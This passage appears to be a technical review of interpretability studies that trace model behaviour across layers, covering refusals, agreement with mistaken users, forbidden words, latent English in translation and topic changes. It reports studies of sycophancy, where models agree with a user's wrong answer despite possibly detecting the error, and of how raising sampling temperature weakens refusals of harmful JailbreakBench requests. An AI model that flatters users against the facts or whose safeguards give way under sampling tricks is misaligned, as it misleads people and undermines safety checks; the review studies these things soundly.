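*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces refusals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers it numbers from 0 to 27. The paper is mainly about temperature, a sampling setting that divides every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds between any two tokens, which makes unlikely openings more likely and refusals less reliable. An appendix examines 17 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench that the model refused under greedy decoding. All 17 replies begin with "I'm sorry, but I" and continue with "cannot", "can't" or "don't".

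They tracked the third token of the reply, "sorry", and the seventh, which is "cannot", "can" or "don" (the tokenizer splits "can't" and "don't"). The table shows the number of replies in which each token ranked first in the whole vocabulary just before the model wrote it.

| Token | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| "cannot", "can" or "don" | 0 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

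"Sorry" first reached the top rank at layer 22 or 23 in every reply. The seventh token varied more, first reaching the top rank between layers 19 and 27 in nine of the ten replies that Howard and colleagues plot individually. At the last layer, it ranked first in only 15 replies. This is two fewer than expected, since the lens there should reproduce the model's output and greedy decoding always picks the top token. Howard and colleagues note elsewhere that the software does not always reproduce greedy replies exactly, so near-ties between tokens such as "can" and "cannot" might explain the two exceptions.

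These readings come after the reply has begun, when the input already contains "I'm" and the model is about to write "sorry". Of the model's 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests, 87 open with the same words. The model may therefore be completing a stock phrase in layers 22 and 23, after settling on refusal at an earlier position. The ranking also compares one word with the whole vocabulary, whereas a refusal log-odds score at the end of the prompt would compare refusing with answering. Howard and colleagues write that their result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

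Some information relevant to refusing is available much earlier. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise ten categories of harm, such as violence and breaches of privacy, from the vector at the last position of the prompt. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a prompt from a category scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On 982 new prompts, the average was already 0.903 at layer 0 and reached 0.937 at layer 22. With shuffled labels, it was 0.497. But every prompt in this test was harmful, so the classifier only had to tell one kind of harm from another. A word such as "gun" might be enough for that, whether or not the model had begun to refuse.

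A different classifier predicts from the same position whether the model will refuse under greedy decoding, which is closer to the decision itself. The paper's method normally generates a few greedy tokens to check whether the reply opens like a refusal, but it skips this check when the classifier is confident. For prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers, this reduced the average length of the check from 2.45 tokens to 1.09. The share of refusals that persisted at a temperature of 2 changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of three test sets. The model's behaviour is therefore often predictable before it writes "I", two positions before the one where Howard and colleagues look for "sorry". As with a tuned lens, the classifier may rely on the topic of the request rather than on a refusal the model has already computed.

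A reply's opening words also don't always show whether it is a refusal. Howard and colleagues took harmful requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding and classified 10,190 sampled replies at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, 95.6% of the replies were still refusals, and 72.5% used a standard opening such as "I'm sorry". At a temperature of 2, 92.5% were still refusals, but only 47.3% used a standard opening. Other refusals might begin with a warning that the act is illegal, or with "I understand" followed by a "but". Counting only standard openings would therefore overstate the drop in refusals, giving 25 percentage points instead of about 3. Temperature changes only the final logits, so the vectors at the end of the prompt were the same at both temperatures.

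Internal signals can also depend on wording. Howard and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that splits a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature at layer 27 was much more active when a reply opened with a refusal. At a temperature of 2, it was active at 56.1% of the first four positions when the sampled reply repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26.3% when the reply opened with a known refusal phrase in different words. Using this feature to measure refusal would therefore underestimate it in the reworded replies.

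Across seven models, Howard and colleagues found that only 31 of 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding began as if the model were going to comply, typically with an offer of help followed by "but I cannot". In those 31, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply. Replies were at most 128 tokens long, so the count leaves out any refusal that came later. The answer format can also hide a preference for refusing, for example when a prompt allows only a single letter.

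### Agreeing with a mistaken user

When a model agrees with a user's false belief, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation. The main evidence comes from interventions on attention heads, but an appendix also traces answers across the layers of three models.

At each layer, Pandey calculates the log-odds of the model's answer over the opposite answer, using 200 pairs of trivia prompts per model. For trials in which the user is wrong, the table gives the average log-odds when the model corrects the user minus the average when it agrees.

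| Model | Layers | Largest difference | Layer of largest difference | Difference at last layer | Readings above the shuffled 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.1 | 19 | 8.9 | 15 of 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 3.5 | 25 of 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.9 | 25 of 81 |

In the two smaller models, the difference peaks and then shrinks by about half. Pandey interprets this as the model detecting the error and then overriding that result in late layers. Danny Halawi and colleagues had earlier described a similar sequence in models given prompts with wrongly labelled examples, where intermediate layers compute the correct label and late layers copy the wrong one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference rises steadily to the last layer, with no separate override. Pandey suggests that the override is spread over many layers at that size.

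A difference can shrink with or without an override. The invented averages below produce the same differences in two ways.

| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| **With an override:** corrects | 12 | 12 |
| agrees | −8 | 3 |
| difference | 20 | 9 |
| **Without an override:** corrects | 22 | 12 |
| agrees | 2 | 3 |
| difference | 20 | 9 |

If there is an override, the trials that end in agreement favour correcting the user at the middle layer, so the log-odds of their eventual answer are negative there. If there isn't, agreement leads throughout those trials, and the difference shrinks because the correcting trials become less one-sided. Plotting the two averages separately would distinguish these cases, but Pandey reports only the difference. The interpretation also depends on the direction of the log-odds. If they always compared disagreeing with agreeing, a late override would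 make the difference grow towards the last layer.

The scale of the logits is another possible explanation. A difference of 20 in log-odds corresponds to a factor of about 500 million in the odds. If the lens produces unusually large logits at layer 19 of Gemma and smaller ones at the end, the difference would shrink even if the balance between the answers stayed the same. Label shuffling doesn't address this, because it tests whether the two groups differ at a layer, not why the difference changes between layers. The peak in Mistral is only two layers from the end, so Pandey's description of it as "mid-layer" hardly fits.

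The largest model shows no peak, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models come from three different developers and only one model is large. Comparing models of different sizes within one family would be more convincing, both here and for the Hard Decision Layer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to test how often seven models of similar size agree with a user's wrong answer. The models answered the questions with and without a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. When the statement was included, they chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claimed expertise changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

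To see where the user's opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They converted the logits of the four letters into a Decision Score:

$$DS_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell(x) - \min_y z_\ell(y)}{\max_y z_\ell(y) - \min_y z_\ell(y) + \epsilon}$$

Here $x$ is one of the letters, $y$ runs over all four, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The letter with the lowest logit gets 0 and the one with the highest gets almost exactly 1. The score removes the overall scale of the logits, which helps with the problem in the Gemma result, but it also removes the size of the top letter's lead. Logits of 5.02, 5.01, 5.00 and 5.00 give scores of about 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and so do logits of 12, 8, 4 and 4.

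In Llama, prompts with and without a user's opinion give similar results up to about layer 10, with neither the correct letter nor the user's strongly favoured. The results separate at around layers 16 to 19, as the correct letter gains when the user has stated no opinion and the user's letter gains when they have. Wang and colleagues place the turning point towards the user's letter at about layer 19. The correct letter never takes a strong lead when the user has stated an opinion.

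The turning point is close to layer 18, where Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found the steepest change in Llama 3.1 8B for three of their four datasets. Their prompts contained no user opinion, so layers 18 and 19 may be where this model's choice of any letter becomes readable. The opinion could have changed the choice at an earlier layer, before the letters' scores reflected it.

Wang and colleagues also propose that agreement emerges in two stages. The preference for the user's letter appears at about layer 19, and they argue that a deeper change in the model's representations follows. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between the lens's distributions with and without the opinion stays negligible through the middle layers and then rises sharply. In one passage they say this divergence peaks at around layer 23 in Llama, but when they choose a layer for activation patching, they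 say it peaks at layer 32, the last layer.

The delay could come from how the two measures work. Suppose adding the user's opinion changes the odds between the correct letter and the user's letter from 9:1 to 1:9. If the two letters together hold 1% of the probability, and the rest of the distribution is unchanged, the KL divergence is about 0.018. If they hold all of it, the divergence is about 1.76. The Decision Score would detect the same complete reversal in both cases. A KL curve can therefore rise several layers after the Decision Score because the letters become more probable, without a second stage in the model's processing.

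The same curves do differ between two ways of stating an opinion. Models agreed on average 13.6% more often with a first-person belief ("I believe") than with a third-person one ("they believe"). In Llama, both wordings had little effect on the KL divergence until about layer 24. After that, the first-person version moved the distribution further from the one without an opinion. This late growth is consistent with the difference in behaviour.

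Pandey describes the new results as an extension of the late override that Wang and colleagues found. But in Pandey's account, the smaller models first favour the correct response and then lose that preference, whereas in Wang and colleagues' readings, the correct letter never gains a strong lead, so later layers have no readable preference to override. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the opinion prevents such a preference from forming.

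The tasks may account for some of this. One requires the model to judge whether the user is right, while the other requires it to produce its own answer. A model can detect that a claim is false without favouring the letter of the correct option. The models also differ, as neither of the two with Decision Scores is among Pandey's three. Running both tasks on one model, and plotting the agreeing and correcting trials separately, would show whether the accounts conflict.

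### Using a forbidden word

When a prompt forbids a word, researchers have a clear token to track. Rana's prompts ask Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer, for example to "The capital of France is ___", and some add that the answer must not include the word "Paris". Rana takes all readings just before the first token of the reply. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

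To compare trajectories, Rana calls a prompt a failure if the greedy answer contains the forbidden word and a success if it doesn't. Among prompts where the word's probability was at least 0.8 without the ban, there were 438 failures and 465 successes. At the last layer, the logit lens gave these average probabilities for the word's first token:

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
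| Failures | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Successes | 0.93 | 0.22 |

With or without the ban, both groups' curves stay near zero through layer 21. Without the ban, they then rise almost identically. With it, they separate between layers 22 and 27. The word's probability keeps rising to the final layer in failures, but peaks at around layer 25 and then falls in successes.

The fall shows that the last few layers can reverse a preference that was readable earlier. A researcher who measured only up to layer 25 would see the forbidden word gaining probability on prompts where the model goes on to obey. But these figures are averages, so they don't show whether the word's probability rises and falls on most prompts or only on some.

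The value of 0.22 also overstates how likely the model was to use the forbidden word. In these successes, the ban lowered the probability of the complete word by 0.90 on average. Since no probability exceeds 1, the word's average probability with the ban was at most 0.10. The remaining 0.12 or more must come from replies that begin with the same token but continue differently. For example, the model may have chosen another word that starts with the same letters.

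A preference can grow without being visible in a probability curve this close to zero, so the curve doesn't support Rana's view that the model is undecided through layer 21. Plotting the log-odds between the forbidden word and the answer the model gives when it obeys would show whether their probabilities had begun to separate earlier.

Patching results in the same paper suggest that the vector just before the reply affects the forbidden word's probability before the curves separate. For 250 prompts, Rana replaced this vector at one layer with the vector from the run without the ban. In failures, doing this at layers 20 to 23 lowered the word's final probability by 0.05 to 0.14. The effect appears even at layers 20 and 21, where the lens gives the word almost no probability.

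Replacing the vector at layers 0 to 17 changed the final probability by less than 0.01. Those layers may still contribute, because the ban is still in the prompt and, as Rana notes, later layers can read it from other positions. For instance, the lower layers might mark "Paris" as forbidden at the position where the ban mentions it, and attention might not bring that information to the last position until layer 20 or later.

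In failures, removing the effect of the ban surprisingly made the forbidden word less likely. Rana attributes this to priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. The probabilities support this for a minority of prompts. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Among the 62 failures where the word was improbable without the ban, the ban raised its probability by 0.41 on average. In most failures the ban didn't raise the word's probability, and in a third of them it lowered it by no more than 0.1. An average curve for failures therefore combines prompts where the ban made the word more likely with prompts where the ban was too weak.

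Rana also compared how much each part of the last layer adds to the forbidden word's logit in the high-probability group. The feed-forward network added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. If every other logit were the same in both cases, the feed-forward difference alone would make the odds of the forbidden word about 16 times higher in failures. But the same layer may also raise the logits of other answers, which these figures don't cover, and what the model writes depends on the balance between them.

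### Answering in another language

Multilingual models make it possible to compare words that have the same meaning in different languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether models trained mostly on English use it as an intermediate step when they write in another language. They studied the three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

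In the main task, the prompt gives four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without a translation. After the French "fleur", for example, the model should write "花", the Chinese for "flower". The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the translation. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probabilities of both "花" and "flower" at every layer. They used 353 translation prompts, 139 prompts in which the model repeats a Chinese word, and 139 in which it fills a gap in a Chinese sentence.

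When the model translated or filled gaps, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of the model.

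The entropy of the whole distribution was about 14 bits in the early layers, close to the maximum of 15 for Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The flat early readings therefore come from a distribution spread over almost the entire vocabulary and, as with the forbidden words, can't rule out a small lead for either language. Entropy then dropped as the English word's probability rose, and increased slightly while probability moved from English to Chinese.

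Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They base this partly on the fact that the vectors in the middle layers are partly orthogonal to the directions that the unembedding uses for tokens. Another explanation is that the model translates "fleur" into English and then "flower" into Chinese. They mention a 2023 press report that made a similar claim about Estonian.

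A toy example shows how the lens could display an English word that the model never computes. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the vector represents a flower, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The unembedding scores "flower" as 1.2 times the first number minus the second, and "花" as the sum of the two. A middle-layer vector of (4, 0) represents the concept but neither language. Ignoring normalisation, "flower" scores 4.8 and "花" scores 4, so the lens shows the English word. A later layer adds 3 to the second number, which changes the scores to 1.8 and 7. The lens then shows the Chinese word, even though no layer translated it from English.

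The repetition task gives some support to the concept explanation. The model can repeat "花" by copying it, so it doesn't need an English translation. The English word still became more probable in the middle layers, though in this task the Chinese word rose alongside it. A shared representation close to English would produce this automatically. Alternatively, the model may translate by default, even when the task doesn't require it.

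The published trajectories cannot show whether the model translates through an English word or through a concept, because both explanations predict that "flower" leads before "花" does. English words with two meanings could provide a better test. "Spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, but Chinese has different words for these. If the model went through the English word, it might sometimes confuse the two when translating from French to Chinese. Such mistakes should be rarer if it went through a concept, because the season and the coil would already be distinct.

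The choice of lens matters especially here because the same language-neutral vector could show no English under the tuned lens but make English the most probable language under the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would teach it to turn a middle-layer vector for a flower into "花", which would hide the English phase. The logit lens could instead overstate English, because it can only express a vector as the tokens that match it best.

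### Comparing the trajectories

The table puts the five sets of readings side by side. Agreement appears twice because the two studies measured different things.

| Behaviour | What the readings compare | Where in the text | Shape across the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "Sorry" with the whole vocabulary | Before the third token of the reply | Takes first place at layers 22 to 23 (numbered 0 to 27) |
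| Agreeing that a claim is right | The model's answer with its opposite, grouped by outcome | End of the prompt | Peak, then decline in two models; steady rise in the largest |
| Choosing the user's letter | The correct letter with the user's | End of the prompt | Separation at around layer 19 of 32 |
| Using a forbidden word | The word's probability in failures and successes | End of the prompt | Near zero through layer 21, then a split; successes peak and fall |
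| Writing Chinese | A Chinese word with its English translation | End of the prompt | English leads from the middle, Chinese in the last layers |

The refusal and forbidden-word studies both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the refusal study, "Sorry" first takes the lead at layer 22. The probabilities of the target words in the forbidden-word study begin to rise at the same layer, even when the prompt doesn't forbid them. These tasks have little in common, so layer 22 is probably where the model converts its vectors into a form that the unembedding can decode, whatever the task. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, a letter choice becomes readable at layers 18 and 19 with or without a user's opinion. A late rise may therefore carry little information about the behaviour being studied.

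A reversal is harder to explain in this way. When a forbidden word's probability peaks at layer 25 and then falls in successes but not in failures, the token and the lens are the same in both groups, and the lens can already read the word. The last few layers must process the two groups differently, or act on a difference that earlier layers left behind. The change from English to Chinese is weaker evidence of a reversal inside the model, because the unembedding may give English words higher probabilities even when the vector favours neither language.

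The 17 existing replies could be used to check whether the timing of "sorry" is specific to refusing. After "I'm sorry," the next word is always "but", which involves no choice between refusing and answering. If "but" also first becomes the top-ranked word at around layer 22, then that layer is where this model's next word becomes readable, whether or not the word signals a refusal.

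## Changing topic in the middle of an answer

Researchers can study refusals, forbidden words and multiple-choice answers by tracking particular tokens at a known point in the text, but a change of topic often has no particular tokens to track and no known point where it happens.

Suppose the model agrees to help with the filing cabinet. It explains where to look for a spare key and how to release the latch, then continues, "Once it is open, it is worth sorting the papers." The reply has moved from opening the cabinet to organising its contents. The first word that clearly belongs to the new topic is "sorting", the eighth in the sentence. Until that word, the sentence could still have become advice on oiling the lock. But the change may have started well before it, since "Once it is open" already treats the first task as finished.

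The model could also have introduced the new topic with "folders", "labels" or dozens of other words, and it could have moved to a different topic. A list of opening words works for refusals, but there is no obvious equivalent for topic changes.

Hu's results suggest that looking instead for a sudden jump in meaning from one token to the next would fail. He linked two tokens if their input embeddings in the model were similar enough, then measured how often consecutive tokens in a reply were linked. The share ranged from 0.07% in gpt-oss-20B to 9.1% in Qwen3-8B, and in five of the six models it was lower than for the same tokens in shuffled order. By this measure, nearly every step in ordinary text is a jump, even when the topic stays the same. Yet two tokens from the same reply were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to be linked than two tokens from the whole vocabulary, partly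 because replies reuse the same punctuation. A topic is easier to recognise from the words in a whole passage than from a single step.

### How a layer-by-layer test could work

To trace the change across the layers, a researcher would need a set of words for each topic, such as "lock", "key" and "latch" for the old topic and "papers", "folders" and "labels" for the new one. As with refusals, the words should come from texts other than the one under study.

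Let $S_\ell(i)$ be the log-odds of the new-topic set against the old-topic set at layer $\ell$ and text position $i$, and let $s$ be the position where the model is about to write the first new-topic word. The test would measure this separation $k$ tokens earlier and subtract the same measurement for texts that stay on the old topic:

$$D_\ell(k) = \overline{S}_\ell(s-k)_{\text{switch}} - \overline{S}_\ell(s-k)_{\text{no switch}}$$

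In the example, if each word is one token and so is the comma, $k = 8$ gives the reading just before "Once". A clearly positive value at layer 20 would mean that words about papers had become more probable relative to words about locks before the sentence began.

Such early readings are difficult with the logit lens and the tuned lens, because both predict the next word. Just before "Once", neither "folders" nor "latch" is likely to come next, because few sentences begin with either word. The Jacobian lens suits this test better, since a word can score highly if the model is likely to write it later.

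The texts without a switch should answer the same request as the texts with one, be about as long, and end at a similar point in a sentence. They should also mention the new-topic words equally often. Otherwise "papers" might score well only because the model has already written it.

If two sampled replies are identical until the random draw sends one to a new topic, every lens reading up to that point is identical too, so the texts can't be matched that closely. A researcher could avoid this by changing the prompt, as Rana did when comparing the same question with and without a ban on a word. For topics, the extra instruction could tell the model to change the subject after three sentences without naming a new one. Alternatively, they could generate 100 continuations from each of many unfinished replies and count how many change topic. If the separation at some layer is higher for unfinished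 replies whose continuations change topic 60 times out of 100 than for those whose continuations do so 5 times, the reading reflects how likely a change is, whichever continuation the user sees.

There may be no published study of how decisions emerge across layers when a model changes topic in the middle of an answer. Hu measured settling layers throughout the generated text but did not compare topics. Other researchers have studied parts of the problem, including switches between categories in a list, recovery from an off-topic passage, and points in a text where the outcome suddenly changes.

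### Switching categories in a list

Leckie and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. People doing this task tend to name a few related animals, such as sea animals, before moving to another group, and the models did the same. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. On average, the models named two or three animals before switching.

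This task avoids several of the difficulties above because almost every item belongs to a known category and each list contains many switches. The researchers generated 100 lists per model. They applied Jacobian lenses to every second layer of four of the models, leaving out Llama-3.2-3B because no ready-made lens existed for it.

They first looked at the score of the next animal just before the model named it. The score was lower when that animal began a new category. The difference was significant from layer 8 upwards in all four models, and the largest difference in each model was between 0.50 and 0.80 standard deviations.

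| Model | Largest drop in the next animal's score | Label's lead one item before the switch | Label's lead at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 (layer 32 of 42) | 0.16 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 (layer 24 of 26) | 0.12 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 (layer 28 of 32) | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 (layer 26 of 28) | −0.17 | 1.10 |

Leckie and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that the model is exploring. But sampling alone would produce much of this effect. After "shark, dolphin", another sea animal is usually more likely than a farm animal. If the model samples "cow" instead, the list switches category at a word that tends to have a low score. The same model state could have led to "whale".

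The category labels, words such as "water" and "pet" that describe a category but do not name animals, are better evidence of anticipation. The last two columns of the table show how much higher a label scored around a switch into its own category than around a switch into an unrelated one, averaged over layers. One item before the switch, the label already scored slightly higher in three of the four models. Qwen showed no such difference, and its values over the preceding items rose and fell without a clear trend.

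The lead at the switch is about 6 to 15 times as large in those three models, but by then the name of the new animal is part of the input. A high score for "water" just after the model has written "shark" may only reflect that sharks live in water. The smaller lead one item earlier could represent a coming change of category. Because these figures average over layers, they show where in the text the new category's label gains, but not at which layer it overtakes the old category's label.

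The probabilities of labels for unrelated categories also rose before a switch, though by less, and then dropped sharply. Leckie and colleagues suggest that several categories compete and the winner suppresses the others. If so, comparing only the old and new topics would miss part of the process.

### Running out of animals

Leckie and colleagues also tested an idea from foraging research, in which an animal leaves a patch once the food there runs low. Among the 25 tokens with the strongest lens scores, they counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this number fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In the two Gemma models and Llama, the correlation was between −0.31 and −0.50, depending on the model and depth.

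The model might switch simply because few animals remain in the category. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation with the total number of unnamed animals in the category, regardless of the lens. In Gemma-2-9B, the lens count predicted switches better than this total did through the first four fifths of the layers, with a correlation up to 0.14 stronger. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama, it was better only in the last fifth, by 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. In Qwen, it was not significantly better at any depth.

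These locations also depend on the cut-off. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect became significant through the upper four fifths of the layers when the cut-off was the 15 strongest tokens instead of 25, and it disappeared when the cut-off was 5. The results support a link between the lens readings and switching in some models, but they don't show that the model runs out of candidates at a particular layer.

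### Pushing a model to switch

To test whether these representations affect the list, Leckie and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. They built one vector for each target category by averaging the J-lens vectors of its animals. Adding it at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B made the next animal come from the target category 68% of the time. But layer 40 is so close to the output that the vector may do little more than raise the scores of those animals' names. Steering with a single label such as "water" is more informative, because the model has to turn the label into an animal. This worked best in the middle or later-middle layers of most models and reached 45% at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B.

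In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a general signal of switching. They trained a classifier to predict a switch from the vector just before it, and tested it on categories it had not seen in training. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72 at layer 26. A perfect score may be impossible, because the random draw decides some switches after the model has computed its probabilities.

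Steering along the classifier's learned direction raised the share of items that were switches from 29% to 70% at that layer, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 7%. Random vectors of the same size left it at about 30%. But at layer 20 of the same model, both directions increased switching, to 75% and 62%, and so did a random vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against the direction barely lowered the switching rate at any layer. Gemma-2-9B therefore has a direction that controls switching at some depths, but the evidence for a switching signal in all the models is mixed.

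Listing animals is also very different from writing the filing-cabinet reply. The categories are fixed, each item is a word or two long, and moving between categories is part of the task. Leckie and colleagues say they do not know whether the same dynamics occur in natural speech or in larger models.

### Returning to the topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model that goes off topic and sometimes returns. They asked it 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering it towards an unrelated subject at every generated token. The steering vectors came from features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and marked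 where a reply explicitly started again.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, which scored 75.

The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of these, so successful restarts made up 3.8% of all steered responses. In four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, the figure was below 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between models. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures leave out any reply that drifted back to the question without an announcement.

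To find features involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activity on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions. This produced 26 features. Setting all of them to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts. The researchers call the 26 features "off-topic detectors" on their project page, but they are more cautious in the paper. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic answers than on correct ones, and some were less active.

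The researchers had found the features with the same 38 questions they used to measure restarts, so they also tried 20 new ones. Removing all 26 features reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8% of about 240 responses, a drop from 12 to 9 that could easily be chance. The drop in total restarts, from about 23 to 14, is somewhat stronger evidence.

### What triggers the restart

The 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in replies that never needed a restart. Their activity began to fall shortly before the model wrote "Wait". This timing might reflect an internal monitor that detects the steering and triggers a restart, but the model's own off-topic text, which it also receives as input, might be enough to prompt one.

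McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving an unsteered copy of the model the first part of a steered, off-topic reply and letting it continue.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
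| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, so the written text can trigger a restart without any disturbance inside the model. The steered model's restart rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

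In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. They used 447 successful restarts and scored only the text that followed, on a different scale from the one above. Steered continuations averaged 8.7 with no helpful text before them, and 30.4 after the researchers supplied an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text. The text that the model actually wrote after its restarts averaged 54.5.

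Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the model's wording, since an explicit correction may guide the model more strongly than an ordinary passage, or from internal mechanisms that the restart activates. Selection could also explain some of the rest, because the 447 cases were sampled for having improved after the restart, while the continuations of the supplied passages included both good and bad ones.

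These experiments measured features across text positions, using an autoencoder that covers only one of the model's 80 layers. They did not measure token probabilities across layers, so they do not show at which layer a restart becomes readable. One could test this by taking the last position before a restart and comparing, at each layer, the probabilities of "Wait" and "Actually" with those of words that would continue the off-topic passage. The unsteered version would be easier to interpret, because steering adds the unrelated subject to the residual stream at layer 33, and a lens might show words about that subject in later layers only because the researchers added it.

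Restarts are rare, but an instruction can make them more common. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A test would also have to score the text after the restart, because a model can write "Wait" without returning to the topic. For instance, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't increase the share of restarts that improved the answer.

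### A theory of topic change in one layer

*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) analyses when a very simple model would change topic without any steering. The model has a single attention layer and can output only tokens that already appear in its input. For each possible last token, the training data determine an order of priority among the other tokens. The paper defines a topic as a complete set of these orders.

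Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez compare a model trained only on topic A with one trained on both A and B, giving each a text from topic A. They count a change of topic when the second model's most likely tokens no longer include those the first model would choose. If the second model's most likely tokens include both those and others, they call the text ambiguous and do not count it as a change.

In this model, a token's score is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the attention each occurrence receives:

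$$\text{score}(t) = n_t\, a_t$$

The first main result is that training on topic B never reverses topic A's priorities, although it can make unequal priorities equal. If "lock" has a higher priority than "paper" in topic A, each "lock" still receives at least as much attention as each "paper". So "paper" can receive more total attention than "lock" only by occurring more often.

Suppose the text contains "lock" once and "paper" three times. The model trained on A might give "lock" an attention weight of 0.7 and each "paper" 0.1, so "lock" outweighs "paper" by 0.7 to 0.3. After training on both topics, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.2. "Lock" still has more weight than any single "paper", but the three together now outweigh it by 0.6 to 0.4. In 85,000 simulated texts, 99.98% of cases agreed with this rule, and Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez attribute the exceptions to numerical approximation.

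If the high-priority tokens are also the most frequent on average, the probability of a topic change approaches zero as the text grows. A low-priority token can outnumber them by chance in a short text, but hardly ever in a long one. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez contrast this with people, whose thoughts they describe as more likely to wander in a long conversation.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model continued the abstract of a scientific paper twice, once with excerpts from that paper and once with excerpts from a second paper added. The two continuations became more similar as the supplied opening of the abstract grew from 10 words to 150. This agrees with the theory but is indirect evidence, because a longer opening gives both continuations more shared material to follow. They could therefore become more alike even if neither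 would ever have changed topic.

The theory does not represent layers, so it cannot predict the layer at which a new topic overtakes the old one. It also excludes the most familiar kind of topic change, in which the model introduces a word not yet used. For a layer-by-layer test, the theory is mainly useful as a warning about repetition. If a reply about locks has mentioned "papers" several times, a growing score for "papers" might come from the repetition alone, so the matched texts need to contain the new-topic words equally often.

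### Turning points in the text

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already generated many continuations from the same unfinished reply, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to find single tokens that change where a text is heading. They first generated one reply with greedy decoding. At each position, they then tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each.

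This gives the probability of each final answer at every point in the reply. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after the model writes token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution before it chooses a token is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

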